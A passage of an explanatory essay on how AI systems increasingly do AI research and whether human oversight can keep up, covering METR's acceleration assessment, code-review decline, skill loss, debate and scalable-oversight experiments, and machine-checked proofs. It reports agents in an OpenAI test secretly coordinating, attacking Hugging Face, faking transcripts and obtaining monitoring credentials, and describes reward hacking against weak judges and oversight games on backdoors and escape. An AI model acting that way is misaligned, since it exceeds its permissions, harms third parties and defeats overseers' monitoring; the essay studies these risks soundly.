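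Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Cotra's inference that labour has already sped up could be right even if the extrapolation is wrong.

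### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own measures of how much work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May 2026, and in the second quarter each engineer contributed about eight times as many lines a day as in earlier years. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

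Kwa shows that researchers' productivity could rise much less than the amount of code they produce. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI does nothing for the other half, eight times as much code makes them √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The result hardly changes if coding is easier or harder to substitute for other work than he assumes. It changes more if AI writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose. In METR's experiment, the central estimate was that programmers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by that leaves about 4.4 times as much code, and once Kwa allows for AI helping more with unimportant code, researchers are only about twice as productive. Some of the extra code is also of little use. Kwa's colleagues have built tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a program to draw the dependencies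 between a project's tasks.

The share of merged code shows who wrote the lines, but it would be the same whether an engineer specified every function or only named a goal. Other figures measure work closer to research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Improving training code is part of AI design, but it suits AI unusually well because the results are easy to check. Anthropic published all these numbers days after filing to sell shares to the public, and nobody outside the company had audited them.

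Companies can also understate how much AI speeds up their work. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. In April, the company had put the overall speed-up "well short" of a doubling and said the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering, with less effect on research judgement. Kwa suggests that this was compatible with a doubling of researchers' own productivity, since the company was also counting compute.

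In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Claude's share of the work might also be quite different from its share of the progress. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a model could easily misjudge how much a person's brief instruction contributed to the outcome. The figure is compatible with McCandlish's summary if the work that Claude leads lies mostly outside the most important parts of training, or if the people supervising it still make the decisive choices.

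The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself and says that people still set its research priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, so a task could count as a success even if the system would not have finished it alone. People may have supplied the judgement by correcting wrong turns, or they may only have granted permissions or restarted stalled programs, in which case the system was more independent than the figure suggests.

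The staff surveys companies use to judge automation have weaknesses. In its February risk report, Anthropic used one to argue that its model could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

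### A test on unpublished research

Few outsiders have tested whether AI can carry out an AI research project from question to result. Kirgis and colleagues published one such test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in July 2026. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings.

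The agents did all the engineering. The original authors then judged the research and rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues also ran one of the two questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether the outcome depended on the model, and got similar results.

This matches Anthropic's April description of a speed-up concentrated in engineering. An agent can write the programs, run the experiments and still produce finished work that experts in the subject do not accept. That is better evidence of who designs AI than the share of merged code, because it separates execution from research judgement.

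But two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on work that competes with their own. The test is also already somewhat out of date, since Anthropic has released stronger models since July and METR's acceleration depends on models stronger than the public has. A developer's own agents also work with colleagues who can correct them and with the company's records of earlier experiments, neither of which the test provided. The result is good evidence that agents given only a research question could not match experts in mid-2026, but it gives little indication of how much those agents would have helped the experts.

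### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy who works at OpenAI, proposes a distinction in Hyperdimensional that helps sort this evidence. In "weak recursion", a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more track. In "strong recursion", a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

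Ball considers METR's assessment undeniably good evidence of weak recursion, but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion there or in the companies' disclosures. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so he asks who specifies them. He suspects that researchers usually do, working towards objectives set by managers. Ball was writing in a personal capacity, but his employer is also automating its research and would be affected by the restrictions he argues against. His question is still fair, but it conflates the well-specified tasks on which METR measured the models with the tasks Anthropic's researchers give to AI. Poorly specified research could still improve a model's performance on benchmarks with clear answers. The better evidence for Ball's view is what employees told METR about using AI as an assistant, together with OpenAI's rate of intervention.

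Some doubt that AI deserves so much of the credit. Ball mentions responses from his colleague David Holtz and from Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, which objected that the redactions left METR's published case without enough empirical rigour, and that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Frontier companies do have more money to spend. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

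Spending could explain the doubled pace of improvement in a capability index only if compute had begun to grow at a faster rate, because steady exponential growth in compute produces only a steady rise in the index. METR has ruled out such a change for training compute.

Ball replies that compute is used for more than training. Anthropic's AI systems also need chips to write code, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results, and frontier developers have increased this "inference compute" enormously since METR's baseline period. He is right that this matters, but it is compatible with the claim that AI caused the acceleration. The AI workforce runs on inference compute, so a company that spends more on it is buying more AI labour. His point does show that the process depends on outside money and would slow if that money stopped growing.

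Compute for experiments is a more serious rival explanation. If Anthropic's researchers could suddenly run many more experiments, they might have made faster progress with no extra help from AI. In Cotra's formula, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour if experimental compute grows as it otherwise would have, but only 4.5 times if the company has twice that much compute. Higher spending on compute could therefore explain part of what she attributes to labour. It is less likely to explain all of it, given how much code AI now writes and how much faster employees say they work, even if their reports are heavily discounted for exaggeration.

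The evidence therefore shows a good deal of weak recursion. AI probably causes most of Anthropic's current acceleration, mainly through people who direct it. Nobody has shown an AI system planning and building its successor, and agents did poorly in the most direct test of independent research.

AI research may already be moving into the wide space between Ball's two categories. If Anthropic's ratings are roughly right, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. A system that leads research decides some of what happens next, so it is more than an input in the way that iron is an input to making iron. But this is still well short of strong recursion as long as a person sets the aim and can reject the result. A company could let AI lead much more of its research while a person stayed formally in charge of every project, which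 is why Ball insists that people should control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

Progress could become hard to follow even before strong recursion. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. Ball accepts that weak recursion could improve frontier models faster over the next year or so than ever before, and make the most capable systems considerably more dangerous.

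## What do human overseers lose when machines do the design work?

A person can have the final say over every project and still lose track of the work, even if experts could understand all of it. There may be too much output to read. People may lose skills they no longer practise, trust automated work more than it deserves, or have no chance to intervene before a decision takes effect. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that volume alone could overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts.

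### More code than people can review

In most software projects, a colleague reads each proposed change before it enters the shared code and comments on lines that look wrong or unclear. AI companies keep their review records private, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes.

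Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183 per cent. By the last quarter, about 17 per cent of changes carried traces of AI use, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

People still reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary changes, as they had in 2024, but they commented less. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46 per cent of the early 2024 rate on changes with no trace of AI and 36 per cent on changes with some trace of it. Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, falling from about half of their changes in early 2024 to about a fifth in June 2026. The fall was smaller in projects active throughout the study. Bodkin and colleagues identified these accounts by volume alone, so nobody knows how much of their code came from AI.

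The fall in comments is smaller when counted per change instead of per line. By the paper's figures, the average reviewed change without traces of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the average number of comments per change fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. The line counts also include generated files and copied libraries, which few people would read closely, and better code may need fewer comments. The data suggest that reviewers are giving each line less attention, but do not measure how well anyone understands the code.

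Some researchers at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and said researchers increasingly depend on models even to see what is happening. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said staff had little choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read another's output, though he thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

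These are individual remarks, and Selsam was arguing a case in a statement about the risks of AI. But the remarks fit the way Anthropic describes its own work. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had reached a stage where people manage AI agents "by exception", stepping in only when something seems to need attention. At the next stage, hundreds or thousands of agents would run at once, and Claude would start most of them.

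Code that no human has read is particularly dangerous in AI research because a flaw in the training process can end up in the model. Fixing the code afterwards does not fix the model, so the company may have to retrain it. Testers may also miss the flaw.

### What review costs in a race

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation to drop review could become. Suppose that review takes a share h of a project's time, and that AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

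1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If human review takes up 10 per cent of a project's original time, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, even if all the other work becomes instant. A rival that drops review has no such limit. If review's share of the original time is h and machines do the rest s times as fast, the rival works 1 + hs/(1 − h) times as fast as a company that keeps review. When h is 10 per cent, this is 1 + s/9, so the rival's advantage grows linearly with the speed of the machines.

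| Speed of all other work | Project speed with review | Project speed without review | Rival's advantage | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times | 10% |
| 10 times as fast | 5.3 | 11 | 2.1 times | 53% |
| 100 times as fast | 9.2 | 111 | 12 times | 92% |
| Instant | 10 | no limit | no limit | 100% |

Review takes as long in the last row as in the first, but a manager sees it grow from a tenth of the schedule to nearly all of it, while a competitor finishes much sooner. The calculation probably understates the pressure on the manager, because it holds review time constant even though AI also produces more code to review.

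A company could avoid some of the delay by running many projects at once, so that machines work on one while another waits for a reviewer. Each project would still take just as long, and the number of reviewers would limit how many the company could finish. The company could also review only a tenth of the work, which would raise the ceiling from ten to a hundred but leave the other nine-tenths unread.

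Skipping review can also lose time if it lets through a flaw that later needs repair. If this happens with probability p, and the repair takes a fraction c of the project's original length, review saves the company time only when pc is greater than 0.1. The company would break even, for example, with a one-in-five chance of a flaw that takes half the original project time to repair. As AI makes repairs faster, c falls, and the company has less reason of its own to review. It might not consider harm to outsiders at all. In this example, competition discourages review even if every company's machines are equally capable, whereas Vinge thought competition would defeat strict safety rules because customers would prefer more capable machines.

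### Skills people stop using

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a similar problem in industrial control. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators' skills up, but operators must still step in when it fails, which is when they need those skills most. The paper is an argument about control systems rather than an experiment, but its reasoning applies easily to AI research. An engineer who no longer writes or debugs training code gets less practice at recognising what is wrong with it.

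The best experimental evidence concerns how people learn skills, not how experts lose them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library none of them had used before. They randomly gave half of the programmers an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

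Programmers with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap Shen and Tamkin put at 17 per cent, or two grade points. They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill an overseer needs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that those without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

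The effect varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, but scored 39 per cent. Two others also had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, scored 65 per cent in 22 minutes. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scores may reflect more curious or able programmers. The results still suggest that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning, and that understanding the code may take only a few more minutes.

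More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. At every level of experience, the programmers without AI scored higher on average. The result may apply to experienced engineers when they learn something new, which AI researchers have to do constantly. It doesn't show how much of an old skill they would lose over several years. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's, and only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents that do more of the work unprompted.

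Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show how hard it could be to make people practise without AI. In the first, 35 per cent of the programmers told not to use AI used it anyway, and in the second about a quarter did, despite more explicit instructions. The researchers eventually changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

In the longer term, the supply of new experts could shrink. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in which companies need fewer junior programmers, and those they do hire learn less because AI does the simple tasks that used to train them. It cites a ten-week experiment with 32 undergraduates in which those who relied more on AI had weaker skills within weeks. A company might not notice the problem for years, because someone who learned badly in 2025 would not be due to take on senior work until 2030 or later.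 But if AI research accelerates as much as some forecasts suggest, the shortage of senior experts could come too late to matter much, and it would be more urgent that people already in charge are losing practice.

The paper also cites research suggesting that people may not notice their skills decaying. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI reported learning less than those without it, so they were at least partly aware of the difference.

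AI can also help people learn. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they could not do before. About 37 per cent described work previously beyond their reach, and some had learned new skills with AI. The survey did not test those skills, and people can finish unfamiliar work without understanding it. The paper also found that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves developers to judge it.

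### Trust in work that is usually right

Skilled reviewers can miss errors too, because they have come to expect good work. Automation researchers distinguish "automation bias", a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it, from "complacency", a tendency to monitor a system less closely when it performs well. Both become harder to avoid as AI improves. If one change in a thousand contains a serious flaw, an engineer who reviews ten a day will find one about every hundred working days, and nearly every careful check in between will seem wasted.

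Fluent output can make this loss worse. *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that people stop checking an answer when it sounds right instead of when they have tested it. An AI system that delivers finished work also removes the intermediate steps in which a person would have stated assumptions or tried unusual cases.

Asking the same assistant to check the work may not help people understand it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, four programmers repeatedly asked the AI to find errors or confirm that their code was correct. They took 31 minutes on average, longer than any other group using AI, and scored 24 per cent on the quiz. Weaker programmers may have asked for more help, so the result does not show that relying on AI caused the low scores.

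In a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and showed less automation bias. Accountability may help less when a reviewer has far more code than anyone could check, because it doesn't reduce the amount of code.

### Too late to intervene: the Hugging Face incident

Wiener's driver saw the wall but reacted too late, whereas OpenAI's staff did not see the danger in July 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at the company broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

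The agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's account as reported by Fortune (2026). That averages one action about every 25 seconds over the five days. Most of the actions failed, but the agents quickly followed each failure with another attempt. Hugging Face said such agents also give defenders more evidence to interpret, so both the volume and the speed of the activity made it harder to follow.

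Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company that day, still unaware that the agents were its own. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found another part of the agents' activity on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. This was eleven days after the attack began and seven days after it ended.

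OpenAI could have noticed the problem much earlier. According to its own account, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw messages between agents and unauthorized internet access. But the leaders with the authority to act, who handled the response to an incident on 5 July, did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the messages.

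An article in the National Law Review notes that none of the agents alerted a researcher, although they knew that they should not cheat. METR found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were fake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also obtained login details for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring. The agents could therefore falsify the records that an overseer might rely on, and they might have been able to interfere with the monitoring.

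The independent evidence covers only part of this history. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings in May fall outside that period, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw and why nobody acted.

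The agents were trying to pass a test, not design a new AI system, so the incident provides little evidence about whether people could judge machine-made designs. It also provides no evidence that OpenAI's engineers had lost their skills or that the agents' methods were beyond human understanding. Three investigators reconstructed much of what had happened in under a week, though only after the attack was over. A single failure also cannot establish how often companies catch such behaviour in time. The incident resembles automated AI research in one relevant way, since both involve large numbers of agents acting faster than people can follow. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research model used only inside the company, so outsiders could not study it beforehand.

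### How much understanding approval requires

Lin and colleagues propose a minimum level of understanding for anyone who oversees AI work, which they call the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". Someone above it can do three things without AI assistance:

- test an output for errors instead of judging whether it looks plausible;
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, including its assumptions and trade-offs;
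- recognise when the evidence is too weak or the risk too high to continue, and pass the decision to someone else.

Being good at one of these does not make up for being unable to do another. An engineer may notice at once that a training run has gone wrong but not know which assumption failed. Lin and colleagues argue that below the threshold, a person can still click "approve", but the result is "empty oversight". Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads", for example, requires a person to supervise the work, correct its course and approve the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues note that someone could do all of that without understanding the outputs.

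People can meet the threshold without being able to do all the work by hand. A programmer may forget a language's exact syntax and still know how a program should behave, how it could fail and why its designers built it that way. To test for this understanding, a company could plant an error in some code and ask the responsible engineer to find it without AI. If the engineer could only hand the problem back to an AI system, that would be a sign of empty oversight.

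Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually. While everything goes well, AI makes up for what people no longer understand, and the gap becomes visible only when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they present no data of their own to support it and do not say how to find the point at which oversight would collapse in a given job. Understanding might instead decline unevenly. An engineer might still be able to diagnose familiar faults but not new ones, so a company would need to test for both.

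Lin and colleagues argue that as AI becomes more reliable, people get less practice dealing with failures and so are less prepared for the rare one that does serious harm. This is their reply to the possible objection that human understanding will matter less as AI becomes more reliable. Their argument is a good reason to keep people in practice only if people could still catch some failures that AI reviewers would miss.

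No one could meet a threshold that required a full explanation of why a model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues would require researchers to understand a system's architecture, its code and the reasons for their decisions, but not the root causes of the model's behaviour. They propose that outside auditors test this understanding in "comprehension audits". A team that passed would know what it had built and which results it had relied on, though it might not know what its model had learned.

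Lin and colleagues also argue that people should not be blamed for systems they cannot realistically understand. If a company cannot give a reviewer the time and information to understand the work, they say, it should change how the AI is used, narrow the reviewer's role, or move responsibility to people who can exercise it. Of the three abilities they require, the ability to reconstruct the reasoning would be the hardest to keep if machines began to produce designs that no engineer could have found.

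## Can people oversee designs they could not have produced?

People regularly judge work they could not have done, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a practical amount of time. Anyone given the two primes can confirm the answer by multiplying them, without knowing how they were found.

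Some AI research has the same structure. Suppose an AI system proposes a training method that supposedly halves the compute a model needs. An engineer can train one small model with the old method and one with the new, then compare the compute they used and their test scores. She doesn't need to know why the new method works or be able to invent it.

Claims about what a model will never do are harder to check, because a single untested input can refute them. If a tester tries n random inputs and sees no failures, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, the rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 failures a day for a model that answers a billion requests daily. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a designer who wanted to hide a fault could tie it to an input that no tester would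 think to try. An engineer who can easily confirm that a method saves compute may therefore find it very hard to confirm that the resulting model is safe.

People can also learn what they could not have discovered. A physics student learns in about four years results that took scientists some three centuries to find. Suppose engineers can learn k years' worth of discoveries, measured at today's pace of research, in one year. They can then keep up with machines that work at up to k times today's pace. For the physics student, k is about 75. If machine research started at today's pace and sped up tenfold every 1.5 years, it would pass that level after about 2.8 years. But the student learns only a small selection of results, from textbooks that generations of teachers have improved, so k may be lower for engineers. If k were 5, machines would pass it after about a year.

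### The nuclear analogy

One view is that people could supervise AI design however far it advanced, in the same way that legislators supervise nuclear power stations. Hardly any legislators could design a reactor, but they pass a law that sets up a regulator, and the regulator employs engineers who inspect the plants and examine their operators. The legislators only have to understand enough to choose competent people, fund them and act on their reports.

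Nuclear inspection works because the inspectors know about as much as the people they inspect. They have studied the same physics and can follow the operators' calculations. If AI systems produced designs beyond any engineer's ability, no human inspector would have comparable expertise. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that nuclear licensing tests whether people understand engineered systems whose principles are well established, while AI has no comparable theory. Even today, an inspector as good as the best engineers at an AI company would have no theory for predicting how a new model will behave.

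Legislators could rely on AI inspectors instead, but they would lose some of the ways laypeople judge human experts. Laypeople can ask a rival expert for a second opinion, look at an expert's record, and find out who pays for the advice. A second opinion from a copy of the same model is hardly independent, and models from different companies may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. The analogy with human experts supports delegation to AI only if the inspectors' errors differ from the designers' and people have some way to decide which to believe when the two disagree.

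*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that automation could give people more to oversee, but also better tools for doing it.

### How scalable oversight works

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods by which people supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. In the simplest method, AI-assisted critique, one model writes a program and another lists possible flaws, such as an input for which the program would give the wrong answer. A person can then confirm the flaw by running the program on that input, even if they lacked the skill to find it.

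*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics sometimes invented problems, so people still had to check the critiques. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise, so it is unclear whether critique gets easier or harder overall as models improve.

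In debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that models learn to argue honestly. Debate might also narrow a long dispute to one step that the judge can check.

Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues to a judge for one answer, whether or not it is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many human errors in consultancy arise because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. An engineer who asks one AI system to explain its own code change is in much the same position as the judge.

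Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on subjects that few people know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges began with a mistaken view of the subject. People chose the correct statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. When groups of people combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy reached 65.3 per cent.

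Guessing would give 50 per cent, so individual judges did only slightly better than chance. That is encouraging for people who started out misinformed, but a company would want much more certainty before approving a new training method. The 507 human judgments are also split across five experiments, so each comparison rests on fewer of them.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation from their own experiments on programming and logic problems, in which debate helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead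 of just summarising them. Judges in these pairings accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could use the same comparison before relying on an AI critic. It could give the critic and the human reviewers a set of designs with known flaws, see which did better, and then check whether the reviewers tested the critic's claims.

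In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor labels examples as good or bad, and the developer trains a stronger model on the labels, mistakes included. If the stronger model already has the necessary ability from its earlier training, the labels only have to show it what people want, and it can do better than its supervisor. But it can also learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, because doing so also fits the labels.

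*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a related failure. Researchers trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The stronger model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors. When a critic argued against it during training, the judge remained accurate and the model got better at mathematics. However, unless the researchers placed limits on both the model and the critic, the critic could learn to exploit the judge instead. The researchers could detect the exploitation because they already knew the correct answers, but on a problem that no person could solve, people might mistake it for progress.

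Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. Almost all the evidence for them comes from experiments with known answers. Researchers need those answers to measure success, but people overseeing real superhuman work would not have them.

### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight fares as the overseer falls further behind. They treated it as a contest and gave each side an Elo score, the rating system that chess players use. An overseer with score E_G beats an opponent with score E_H with probability

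p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Two sides with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about one contest in eleven. Engels and colleagues took each model's general ability from a public ranking in which users vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. They then had the models play four games and estimated how well an overseer would do against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

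| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find a secret opponent in a group through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in debate, so the debate figure is much less impressive than it looks. In the other games, random play would have a success rate close to zero. As the gap widened beyond 400 points, success generally fell further, and in debate it settled near 50 per cent.

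These estimates already include the benefit of "nested" oversight. People would use a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next, rather than supervise a much stronger model directly. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage. An overseer 400 points weaker in general ability then has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in a single step. With two steps of 200 points each, the chance is 76 per cent per step, or 58 per cent overall. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 56 per cent. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, extra steps lower the overall chance.

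The type of task therefore matters as much as the size of the gap. In Backdoor Code, more general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers succeeded by writing more backdoors that worked, but these were no better hidden. In the other games, greater ability helped the overseer more. This gives developers a reason to organize their research so that AI systems defend specific claims to a critic instead of handing over a large body of code for somebody to search.

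Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each new generation of AI escapes oversight with probability p, and people can never recover from a failure, the chance of remaining in control after n generations is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 per cent, the chance of remaining in control falls to a half after about 69 generations. That takes nearly six years if a new generation appears every month, but about nine months if one appears every four days. Faster development would need more reliable oversight of each generation to be equally safe over the same period.

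These numbers are all rough, because they come from small games in which the models were instructed to deceive or evade, and far more capable models have appeared since 2025. The calculation for nested oversight also treats each step as independent, but a flaw that gets past one overseer might well get past the next. The results give reason to doubt that oversight will keep up by itself, but they can't support a precise forecast.

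### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, people can check proofs in a way that doesn't become less reliable as the author becomes more capable. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write a mathematical statement together with its proof. A computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. If the checking software works properly, a reader can trust the result even if the proof is too long or strange for anyone to follow.

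OpenAI tried this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced mostly by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of computing each. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

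The remaining papers did not have that check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected two related papers. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, but without Lean, a human reader has to notice the error.

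Finding suitable readers takes time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a formal verification. Even specialists could not follow some of the others. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". A formal proof in Lean would let him trust the solution, but it might not help him understand it or use its ideas elsewhere.

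The check also covers only the statement someone has written in Lean. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and states the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list would pass. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. This omission is easy to see, but a similar one in a hundred pages of technical definitions would be much harder to find.

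Someone who reads the paper accompanying a computer-checked proof may still not know what the computer checked. In a case from September, OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, did not correspond to the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case someone who studied the paper would have understood an argument the computer never checked.

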